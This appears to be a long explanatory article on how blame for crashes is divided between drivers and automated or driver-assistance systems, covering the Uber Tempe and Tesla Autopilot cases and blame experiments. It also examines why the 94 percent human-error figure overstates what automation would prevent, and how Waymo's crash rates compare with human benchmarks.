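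In the same year, the NTSB began its finding on the DuPont derailment with the owner of the track. It could have begun its finding on the Uber crash with the company. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB may have treated the cases differently because the DuPont engineer was trying to find his braking point, whereas Vasquez was neglecting her main task.

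The criminal case was more one-sided. *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reports that in March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that police investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor said she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyers maintained that she had been looking at a work messaging program while the television show played on another phone, and argued that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car.

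Prosecutors can charge an individual much more easily than an organisation, so the lack of charges against Uber is weak evidence of how much it contributed to the death.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla sells its driver assistance system, Autopilot, to ordinary motorists, who have no supervisor and no training as test operators. The NTSB investigated several crashes involving Autopilot. In May 2016, a Model S drove under a truck crossing the highway in Williston, Florida. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. In January 2018, another Model S hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. The NTSB included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of both crashes, and also criticised Tesla's design for letting drivers disengage from driving.

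The board listed the machine first among the probable causes in only one of its main Autopilot cases. In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Autopilot steered a car into the area between a highway and an exit ramp, where it hit a barrier. The board listed that steering first, and then the driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone. In the Williston and Culver City crashes, the software had failed to brake. Investigators may find it easier to name a machine as the cause when it does something wrong than when it fails to act.

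NHTSA, which can order recalls, has gone further than the NTSB in treating inattention as a problem with the car. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. A software update added more warnings and checks. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. A police officer could reasonably have recorded each crash as driver inattention, but NHTSA saw a pattern that pointed to a weak design, and it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed it.

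Later investigations concern Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still requires supervision. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports covered 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua story in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2026). A separate investigation of crashes in poor visibility, opened in 2024, has become an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles, which Electrek describes as one step from a forced recall. If FSD runs a red light, police can fine the supervising driver for something NHTSA is investigating as a possible defect.

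### A jury divides the fault

A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault, which the American road survey could not do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

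In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

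Tesla's supporters emphasise the driver's larger share of the fault. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages make no sense when the jury found the driver, McGee, "primarily responsible". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to a legal duty for carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Tesla also had a strong factual argument, because McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

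The argument for holding the driver responsible is that drivers agree to stay alert and ready to take over under the manufacturer's terms of use, and they choose when to switch the system on. This is a good reason to hold McGee responsible, since bending down to find a phone at 62 mph would be negligent in any car. It's a weaker reason to blame a driver whose mind wanders after an hour of uneventful supervision, because agreeing to stay alert doesn't lengthen anyone's attention span. A manufacturer that knows how people behave can design for this, for example with a camera that checks where the driver is looking.

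### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human supervisor of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person with limited control over the system absorbs the moral and legal blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. She developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made that accident worse by shutting off cooling pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them.

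The Tempe crash fits Elish's concept only in part. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, Vasquez could have seen the danger through the windscreen, and she had a brake pedal. But she had no control over the conditions that made her inattention so dangerous, such as the disabled emergency braking and the removal of the second operator. Elish's concept describes these conditions well, but it can't be used to determine how much blame the operator deserves.

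Experiments are a better test of whether people blame the machine less. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants to read about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian and to rate the blame on a scale up to 100. When a machine drove under human supervision, stayed on a fatal course and the human failed to step in, 382 participants gave the machine an average of 59.5 points. They gave it 75.6 when a fully automated car made the same mistake. The machine's driving was equally bad in both cases, so the presence of a human reduced the blame it received.

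When only the supervisor made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian while the car was on a safe course, ratings were similar for human and machine supervisors. In an earlier version of the research, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) reported average ratings of 53 for humans and 50 for machines in these shared-control cases, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

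The size of the effect is uncertain. When the human and the machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the human about 17 points more in each of the first two studies, but only 2.6 points more in the largest, which had 2,000 participants. Awad and Levine and their colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient towards faulty automation. The Benavides jury put most of the fault on the driver, but it was not lenient towards Tesla, which it ordered to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

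Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, looked at whether people make allowances for a driver who could hardly have reacted. Their 250 participants each read about a car that drove itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly signalled the driver to take over and crashed. Participants understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame them less for it. They put about as much blame on drivers whose minds had wandered as on those who had chosen to read the news, and they rated the manufacturer's responsibility about 56 points lower than the driver's. Jurors hear far more evidence, including evidence about the design, so these ratings are probably a better guide to first reactions than to verdicts.

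### How these crashes enter the statistics

American records of such crashes come mainly from manufacturers and the police. Since 2021, NHTSA's crash-reporting order has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window includes crashes in which the system switched off, or the driver grabbed the wheel, just before the collision. But the reports establish only that the system was on during that window. Manufacturers do not have to assign a cause, and a crash can qualify even if the software was not at fault.

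Outsiders often cannot fill this gap because NHTSA redacts many of the reports it publishes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey for which the public record confirms that driver assistance was on, but other details are withheld. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the same problem in three more cases.

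Police crash forms record causes or contributing circumstances, but officers are badly placed to judge software. Since 2017, NHTSA's model for these forms has included fields for a car's level of automation and whether the automation was in use, but states can decide whether to adopt them. An officer at the roadside often has only the driver's word for what the system was doing. In Tempe, Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, and the tablet's data contradicted her. It is much easier for an officer to establish that a driver was holding a phone than that the software misclassified a pedestrian.

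*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* uses press reports of crashes from 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving accounted for 28.7 percent of contributing factors in crashes of partly automated vehicles and 9.8 percent in crashes of other vehicles. Fatigue accounted for 18.5 and 12.1 percent, respectively. Automation may have made these drivers less attentive, but journalists may also look harder for a distracted driver when a car has driver assistance. In about 80 percent of the crashes of partly automated vehicles, the reports listed only one factor, so a report that listed distraction would usually have left out any fault in the software.

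If investigators record a crash as driver error when the driver failed to catch a mistake by the software, the software's failure adds to the figure that people use to argue for more automation. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 crashes, 900 are attributed to drivers. Driver assistance then prevents 200 of those 900 but causes 50 new crashes in which the software makes a mistake and the driver fails to catch it, leaving 850 in total. If investigators attribute the new crashes to drivers, the drivers' share is 750 out of 850, or 88 percent. If they attribute them to the vehicle, it is 700 out of 850, or 82 percent. The technology prevents more crashes than it causes in this example, but the statistics show the crashes it causes only if investigators attribute them to the vehicle.

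This can have had almost no effect on national percentages so far. NHTSA's survey predates such systems, and manufacturers reported only 392 crashes with Level 2 systems in roughly the first ten months of the reporting order, when American police were recording about half a million crashes a month. The effect matters more when people judge driver assistance by the recorded causes of its crashes, because most of those crashes may be recorded as driver error.

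The bias could eventually reverse if cars stop needing a supervisor. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). If a supervised Tesla speeds past a school, the police can record a speeding driver, but a robotaxi has no driver to record. Replacing supervised cars with robotaxis could therefore reduce the recorded share of human error even if the software drove no better.

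## Why is the share of accidents with human error not the share that automation would prevent?

NHTSA's researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in about 94 percent of the crashes they surveyed. To reduce crashes by 94 percent on that basis, automated cars would have to avoid every one of those crashes and cause none that a human driver would have avoided. The survey covers only human drivers, so it contains no evidence on either point. Estimating what automation would prevent therefore requires other numbers, most of which are much less certain than the 94 percent.

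### Building an estimate

Start by dividing present crashes into classes that do not overlap, so that each crash belongs to exactly one. Call a class's share of all crashes *s*. Then estimate the effectiveness of automation in that class, *e*, meaning the fraction of those crashes that it would prevent, from 0 to 1. Multiplying *s* by *e* for each class and adding up the results gives the preventable share, the fraction of present crashes that automation would stop. But automation will also cause some new crashes. Call these *n*, as a percentage of the present total, and subtract them:

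net reduction = sum of (*s* × *e*) − *n*

The values of *e* and *n* in the example below are invented. The shares come from *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020), a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund.

| Class of crash | Share (*s*) | Effectiveness (*e*) | Percentage of all present crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only failed to detect a hazard, or was incapacitated | 33% | 0.9 | 29.7 |
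| Other driver errors, such as speeding or misjudging a gap | 61% | 0.5 | 30.5 |
| Vehicle failure or unknown cause | 6% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Preventable share | | | 60.8 |
| New crashes (*n*) | | | −8.0 |
| Net reduction | | | 52.8 |

Drivers erred in 94 percent of these crashes, but automation reduces the total by only 52.8 percent. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Net reduction |
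|---|---|
| Automation prevents 20 percent of the "other driver errors" class instead of 50 | 34.5% |
| Automation prevents 80 percent of that class | 71.1% |
| Automation prevents 50 percent of the "vehicle failure or unknown" class instead of 10 | 55.2% |
| New crashes equal 20 percent of the present total instead of 8 | 40.8% |

The result depends mostly on how well automated cars handle the 61 percent of crashes in which drivers did something other than fail to detect a hazard. These are also the crashes for which *e* is hardest to guess.

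Existing driver assistance gives some idea of how widely *e* can vary. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of 3.7 million General Motors vehicles in which driver-assistance systems reduced crashes by 3 to 81 percent, depending on the system. Shetty and colleagues expect a fully automated car to do little better in each type of crash than the driver-assistance system that addresses it. That seems too pessimistic, since automatic emergency braking acts only in the last moments before a collision, whereas an automated car can keep a longer distance from the car ahead for the whole trip.

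The formula counts a crash that scrapes a bumper the same as one that kills someone, so an estimate for deaths needs the shares for fatal crashes instead. The result could well be higher. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, another paper by Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues, cites figures showing that impaired driving plays a part in 28 percent of American fatal crashes. In the IIHS analysis, incapacitation (including drink and drugs) accounts for only 10 percent of crashes of all kinds, though the definitions differ. Drink and drugs don't impair an automated car, so *e* should be close to 1 for many of the deaths involving impaired driving.

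So far the example assumes that every car is automated. The Next Web (2020) pointed out that IIHS had made the same assumption, and that reductions would be smaller if only some cars were automated. If automated cars drive a fifth of the total distance, and crashes on that fifth fall by 52.8 percent, the national total falls by about 10.6 percent. The reduction also depends on which fifth they drive. Robotaxis will prevent fewer drink-driving crashes than expected from the national shares if they replace sober taxi drivers, and more if they take people home from bars.

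People may also travel further when they don't have to drive. If total distance rises by 20 percent and crashes rise in proportion, crashes in the original example rise from 47.2 to 56.6 percent of their present number (47.2 × 1.2), and the reduction shrinks from 52.8 to 43.4 percent. Distance would have to more than double before crashes returned to their present number, so extra travel is unlikely to cancel a large safety gain, though it could easily cancel a small one.

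### When causes overlap

The classes in the formula must not overlap, but in most published lists of crash causes they do. In *In-Depth Analysis of Crash Contributing Factors and Potential ADAS Interventions* (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems), Seacrist, Maheshwari and colleagues reviewed 369 crashes from a large American project that had filmed volunteers driving their own cars. They found driver error in 97 percent of the crashes, an environmental factor in 33 percent and a vehicle factor in 1 percent, so the causes overlap, as they did in the Indiana study. The 97 percent figure is nearly circular, because the researchers had selected only crashes in which the filmed driver made an obvious error.

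They also judged which driver-assistance systems could have intervened in each crash. Automatic emergency braking could have done so in 48 percent of the crashes, communication between vehicles in 38 percent and driver monitoring in 24 percent. These figures add up to 110 percent because the same crash can count towards several of them. On average, 3.4 systems could have intervened in each crash, so adding the figures does not give the share of crashes that the systems would prevent together.

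Suppose that braking could prevent 48 of 100 crashes and communication could prevent 38, including 30 that either could prevent. If carmakers introduce braking first, it prevents 48 crashes and communication then prevents another 8. If they introduce communication first, it prevents 38 and braking then prevents another 18. The total is 56 in either order, not 86, but the number of crashes attributed to each system depends on which came first.

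Other safety measures also prevent some of the crashes that automated cars would prevent. If a city replaces a dangerous junction with a roundabout, drivers will have fewer crashes there, which leaves fewer for automated cars to prevent. The IIHS shares come from crashes between 2005 and 2007, and automatic braking has probably since eliminated some of the crashes in which drivers failed to notice a stopped vehicle. A forecast based on the old shares would wrongly count those crashes among the ones automated cars would prevent.

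The figures for individual systems are also less reliable than they seem. The 48 percent for automatic braking is the share of crashes in which it could have intervened, not the share it would have prevented, so it is closer to *s* than to *s* × *e*. The two people who coded the crashes also listed exactly the same systems in only 17 percent of cases before they discussed their answers.

### Accidents that people avert

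Accident files cannot provide *n*, because they leave out nearly all the occasions when a driver avoided a crash. Researchers who study near misses call an event a "traffic conflict" if it would end in a crash unless someone braked, swerved or took other evasive action. For left turns across oncoming traffic, Shetty and colleagues use an estimate of 1,490 conflicts for every collision. At that rate, an investigator sees the one collision but not the other 1,489 conflicts, in which someone acted in time to prevent a crash.

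If an automated car perfectly handled the one conflict that now ends in a crash but failed in 3 of the 1,489 that people get out of, it would triple the number of crashes. Its preventable share would still be 100 percent, because it would prevent every current crash of this kind. Its failure rate in those 1,489 conflicts would be only 0.2 percent, which would look excellent in most tests.

The exact ratio depends on how researchers define a conflict, and an automated car could get into fewer conflicts by waiting for larger gaps. In mixed traffic, oncoming human drivers would also still prevent some collisions. Still, this is a serious problem for anyone who estimates the benefits of automation from accident reports alone. In the Tempe crash, the automated system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Human drivers make many mistakes with pedestrians, but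 they don't make this one, so reports of their accidents could not have predicted it.

American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, according to Shetty and colleagues. At 12,500 miles a year, that is about one crash every 40 years. Drivers make mistakes much more often than they crash because most mistakes have no consequences and other drivers compensate for many of the rest.

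### Comparing crashes with ordinary driving

A behaviour can be common in crashes because it is common all the time. If half of all drivers have the radio on, and the radio has no effect on crash risk, about half of the drivers in crashes will have it on too.

The filming project that supplied Seacrist's crashes also recorded ordinary driving, so researchers can check for this. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, by Dingus, Guo and colleagues, compared the project's recordings of 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage with 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving. Nearly 90 percent of the crashes involved driver-related factors, including error, distraction, impairment and fatigue, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016).

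Richard Young, a driving safety consultant who re-analysed the project's data, lists the totals in *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*:

| | Crashes | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | 68.3% | 51.9% |
| Driver errors, such as speeding or failing to give way | 73.7% | 9.0% |

Dingus and colleagues found distraction in more than two thirds of the crashes, but also in more than half of ordinary driving, which gives an odds ratio of only 2.0. They also estimated that driving while distracted was twice as risky as "model driving", meaning driving while alert, attentive and sober.

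If distraction doubles the risk, about half of the crashes that involve a distracted driver would have happened anyway. Eliminating distraction would then prevent about 34 percent of crashes, even though 68 percent involve it. This rough calculation assumes that the odds ratio measures only the effect of distraction, not other differences in the people or places involved. Young notes that neither analysis matched the crashes with ordinary driving by time of day or distance from a junction. Drivers may also choose quiet moments to look at their phones.

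Some activities that look like distractions were associated with a lower crash risk. Drivers interacting with a child in the back seat, for example, crashed less often than model drivers, perhaps because people drive more carefully with a child in the car. Yet an investigator who learned that a driver had been talking to a child just before a crash might well list the conversation as a factor.

Comparing crashes with ordinary driving changes the figure for driver errors much less. The totals in the table give an odds ratio of about 28, so nearly all of the 73.7 percent would remain after the same correction. This is good evidence against the view that errors appear in crash records only because investigators look for them.

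But when the project's staff coded the recordings, their definition of a driver error included "what the driver did to cause or contribute to the crash". Ordinary driving involves no crash, so they may have overlooked actions there that they would have coded as errors if a crash had followed. The coding also changed the results. In a later version of the database, Young found driver errors in 50.7 percent of the crashes and 8.1 percent of ordinary driving, although the number of crashes had fallen only from 905 to 834.

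The estimated risk of speeding depends heavily on how speeding is defined. Dingus and colleagues found an odds ratio of 12.8 for speeding, which drivers did in 2.77 percent of ordinary driving. Young argues that they had combined two behaviours. When he separated them and excluded drivers who were also distracted, impaired or making another error, the odds ratio was 5.4 for exceeding the speed limit and 71.5 for driving within the limit but too fast to be safe.

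Hindsight has probably inflated the second number, but the difference still matters for automation. It is easy to program a car to obey the speed limit, but much harder to program it to recognise that 40 mph is too fast on a particular bend in the rain. Young's figures suggest that the harder ability could be more valuable for each mile on which it is needed.

Other sources give different shares for distraction. A later NHTSA estimate, which also used naturalistic observation, put distraction at 29 percent of all crashes in 2019. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* linked nearly 17,000 crashes recorded by safe-driving apps with police reports from four states and found that the reports missed some phone use. The shares in an estimate are therefore also uncertain, though usually less so than *e* and *n*.

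### A third of crashes, or 72 percent?

The best-known attempt to turn the 94 percent into a preventable share came from IIHS in June 2020. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, went back to the crashes in NHTSA's survey and sorted the drivers' contributions into five categories:

- Sensing and perceiving errors, such as distraction or recognising a hazard too late.
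- Predicting errors, such as misjudging another vehicle's speed.
- Planning and deciding errors, such as speeding or following too closely.
- Execution and performance errors, such as steering too sharply to avoid something.
- Incapacitation, by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep.

They then imagined that every vehicle was automated. These vehicles could perceive hazards better than people and could not be incapacitated, but otherwise made the same choices as human drivers. They would avoid crashes in which the human driver was incapacitated or made only sensing errors. Sensing errors alone accounted for 23 percent of crashes and incapacitation for 10 percent, so the other 67 percent could still happen.

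If a speeding driver noticed a stopped car too late, Mueller and colleagues did not count the crash as preventable, because a car with better sensors might still have been going too fast to stop. Exclusions like this are why their 23 percent is so much lower than the 41 percent of critical reasons that NHTSA had classified as recognition errors. The 67 percent of crashes that would remain include those with planning or deciding errors (41 percent of all crashes), execution errors (23 percent) and predicting errors (17 percent). These shares add up to 81 percent because some crashes involve more than one of these types of error.

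In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), IIHS said that automated vehicles might prevent only about a third of crashes if they drove too much like people, and that designers could avoid more by putting safety ahead of speed and convenience. Some coverage left out this condition. A Reuters story, which Insurance Journal published as *Autonomous Car Makers Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crashes* (Bellon, 2020), described the IIHS study as suggesting that driverless cars could prevent only a third of US crashes.

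Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition whose members included Ford, Waymo, Lyft and Daimler, objected to the IIHS study on the day of publication. Its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) argued that designers can program automated vehicles never to speed or break traffic laws. PAVE put the share of crashes due to those behaviours at 38 percent, added the 34 percent that IIHS had already accepted as preventable, and concluded that automated vehicles would prevent 72 percent of crashes.

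(PAVE wrote 34 percent and not 33 because the first version of the study, whose abstract appears in The Auto Channel's *IIHS Says Autonomous Vehicles Have Crashes Too* (2020), gave 24 percent for sensing errors. PAVE also described the 34 percent as a share of road deaths, but it is a share of crashes, few of them fatal.)

Putting both estimates into the formula makes the disagreement easy to see:

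| Class of crash | Share (*s*) | *e* in the IIHS scenario | *e* according to PAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing errors only, or incapacitation | 34% | 1 | 1 |
| Speeding or illegal manoeuvres | 38% | 0 | 1 |
| All other crashes | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Preventable share | | 34% | 72% |

PAVE used the same shares as IIHS and changed only one value of *e*. The two sides disagree about how engineers will design cars, so more crash investigations would not settle the argument.

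PAVE was right that nobody sets out to build a car that speeds as often as people do, so an *e* of 0 would be a poor forecast for this class. But an *e* of 1 is too optimistic, because a car that obeys the limit might still hit something that a speeding driver hit, only less hard. With an *e* of 0.7 instead of 1, PAVE's total would be about 61 percent. The 38 percent is also slightly too high, because PAVE added 23 percent for speeding to 15 percent for illegal manoeuvres, and a driver can do both in one crash. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) lists these with two smaller decision errors of 3 percent each. The four add up to 44 percent, but planning and deciding errors as a whole occurred in only 41 percent of crashes.

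Both estimates also leave out *n*. IIHS acknowledged that preventing even a third of crashes would require sensors that worked perfectly and systems that never malfunctioned. PAVE called determining crash avoidance rates "fundamentally speculative", which applies equally to its own estimate of 72 percent.

PAVE's strongest point was its reply to IIHS's warning that riders might want cars to drive faster than was safe. Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports PAVE's response that no developer had even hinted at giving riders that choice. That may be true, but designers still have to choose between safety and speed. If its allegations are correct, the October 2026 petition about Tesla robotaxis in school zones suggests that companies will not always choose as PAVE promised.

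Even a car that obeys every law faces a trade-off. Shetty and colleagues analyse a car turning left while a queue of vehicles opposite blocks its view of oncoming traffic. An oncoming driver would first see the turning car from about 12 metres away. A driver who reacted in a very quick 0.7 seconds and then braked hard could stop in time only from 17 mph or less. Oncoming traffic at such a junction usually moves faster.

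The automated car can't guarantee safety here, however good its sensors are, because the queue blocks their view. It can wait for a safer moment, but according to the group's other paper, it would have to wait more than three minutes in this situation to bring the risk down to that of human drivers. Communication between vehicles, a sensor at the junction, or a route without the left turn would solve the problem. Otherwise, the company has to decide how much delay its passengers and the drivers behind them will accept, and *e* depends partly on that decision.

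Some critics of the 94 percent figure make the same mistake with a smaller number. Shetty and colleagues write that obvious errors, such as drunk driving and breaking traffic rules, cause about half of all crashes. Elsewhere, they write that automation would reduce crashes by about half, citing the same three studies for both claims. The two percentages would be equal if automated cars prevented all the crashes due to obvious errors, prevented no others and caused no new ones, or if deviations from these conditions happened to cancel out. Fifty percent may be a better guess than 94, but justifying it still requires values for *e* and *n*.

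### Crashes outside the 94 percent

Automation could also prevent crashes in which the driver was not the critical reason, so the 94 percent is not an upper limit. Mueller gives an example from NHTSA's survey. A 1993 Toyota Camry was going downhill round a bend in the rain, at close to the 40 mph limit, when it slid on standing water, crossed the road and hit a utility pole. Its rear tyres had no tread left. The survey's researcher gave the tyres as the critical reason, so the crash is among the 2 percent attributed to vehicles. But the researcher also listed "too fast for conditions" as an associated factor.

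An automated car might have slowed down for the water, or its owner might have kept it off the road until it had new tyres. The crash of the pickup truck with worn rear tyres was very similar, but the researcher chose the driver's speed as the critical reason. A slower vehicle would probably have stayed on the road, whichever code the researcher picked.

Shetty and colleagues also expect more cautious driving to prevent some of the crashes attributed to the environment. The driver who missed the stop sign behind the leaves could not have known it was there, but an automated car with the sign on its map would have stopped. However, an outdated map could cause a crash at a junction where a human driver would have read a new sign.

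An automated car in mixed traffic may avoid crashes that other drivers start, so the 94 percent does not limit what it can do either. Suppose that in every two-car crash one driver makes the mistake and the other has a chance to avoid the collision. If a fifth of cars, chosen at random, are automated and never make the first mistake, human drivers still start 80 percent of the present crashes. An automated car would be the other car in a fifth of those. If the automated cars can avoid none of them, crashes fall by 20 percent. If they avoid half, they prevent a tenth of the remaining 80 percent, and the total reduction is 28 percent.

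Automation can also contribute to crashes that are counted as human error. If an automated car brakes hard for a plastic bag, the driver behind may run into the automated car. Police would probably record the driver behind as following too closely.

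## What do measured crash rates show for automated cars?

Researchers can compare crash rates without knowing why anyone crashed. If human drivers have four crashes per million miles and automated cars have one on the same streets, the automated cars' crash rate is 75 percent lower. That count includes any crashes the automation causes, so the comparison gives the net reduction without separate guesses for *e* and *n*.

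The difficulty is in choosing the human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers used for comparison. A bad choice can make the same automated car look much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

### What a fair benchmark needs

The human drivers in the benchmark should drive on roads similar to those the automated cars use, because crash rates differ between freeways and city streets, and between dense city centres and suburbs. Both sets of figures should also cover crashes of the same severity, reported under the same rules. Those rules used to differ widely, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or do more than about $1,000 of damage, and around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Until 2025, companies running automated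 cars had to log almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot.

It also matters whether the benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A robotaxi company reports every crash its own cars have, so the fair comparison is with the second figure. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis, gives the American rates for 2022 as 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Anyone who compares a robotaxi with the 1.9 makes it look about three quarters more dangerous than it is. (The figure of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which Shetty and colleagues use, appears to count crashes. A driver has one about every 300,000 miles.)

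### Fifty million miles in four cities

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. Both figures exclude freeways.

The data on automated cars began as 1,692 reports that several operators had sent to NHTSA. The researchers removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents under manual control and incidents that weren't really crashes, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They treated any crash with an airbag deployment as one that would be reported, but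 did not take a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene as a sign that it would be. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.

Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car without a human driver:

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
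|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −75 to −60% |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% | −98 to −63% |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% | −65 to +3% |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | −61% | −74 to −41% |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | −85% | −94 to −60% |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | +19% | −62 to +269% |
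| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% | −89 to −68% |

The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance. The 40 percent reduction in being hit from behind is less certain, because its interval just includes zero, but it is still evidence against the worry that robotaxis are hit from behind more often because they brake oddly. We can conclude almost nothing from the cyclist figure, because it is based on three crashes.

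The researchers' reading of the incident descriptions affects the result more than any other step. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83 percent above the human rate. The favourable result depends on the researchers' judgement that most of those 372 incidents were too minor for anyone to report. They knew which company's cars each description covered, and the companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions.

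The researchers left out 308 of Waymo's driverless incidents, and they would have to be wrong about 139 or so of them for Waymo's rate to reach the human rate. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports, and found them in 68 percent of the crashes they had coded "yes" and 16 percent of the incidents they had left out. If 16 percent of the incidents left out belonged in the count, Waymo's rate would still be 44 percent below the human rate.

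Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied widely between cities. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 3 percent higher in Austin. The Austin result is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9, so it is too uncertain to count for or against Waymo.

The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss because it is based on 25 crashes in 16 million miles. The benchmark may explain part of it, since the human figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove roughly within the city.

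More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where people had the highest crash rate. Arizona requires a police report for damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, and this lower threshold probably adds minor crashes to the human count. In the other three cities, Waymo had 33 crashes, while people driving the same miles at local crash rates would have had about 61. That reduction of 46 percent is still large, but well below the 68 percent with Phoenix included.

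### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which adds Atlanta to the four cities. The latest release available in late November 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles up to June. The company reports that, compared with the benchmark, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, 82 percent fewer with any injury, and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed. They had about 3 of the serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate, and about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected.

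Although Waymo assesses its own safety, the crash reports are compulsory, NHTSA can act against a company that leaves some out, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The choice of benchmark is more open to criticism. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues use 1.27.

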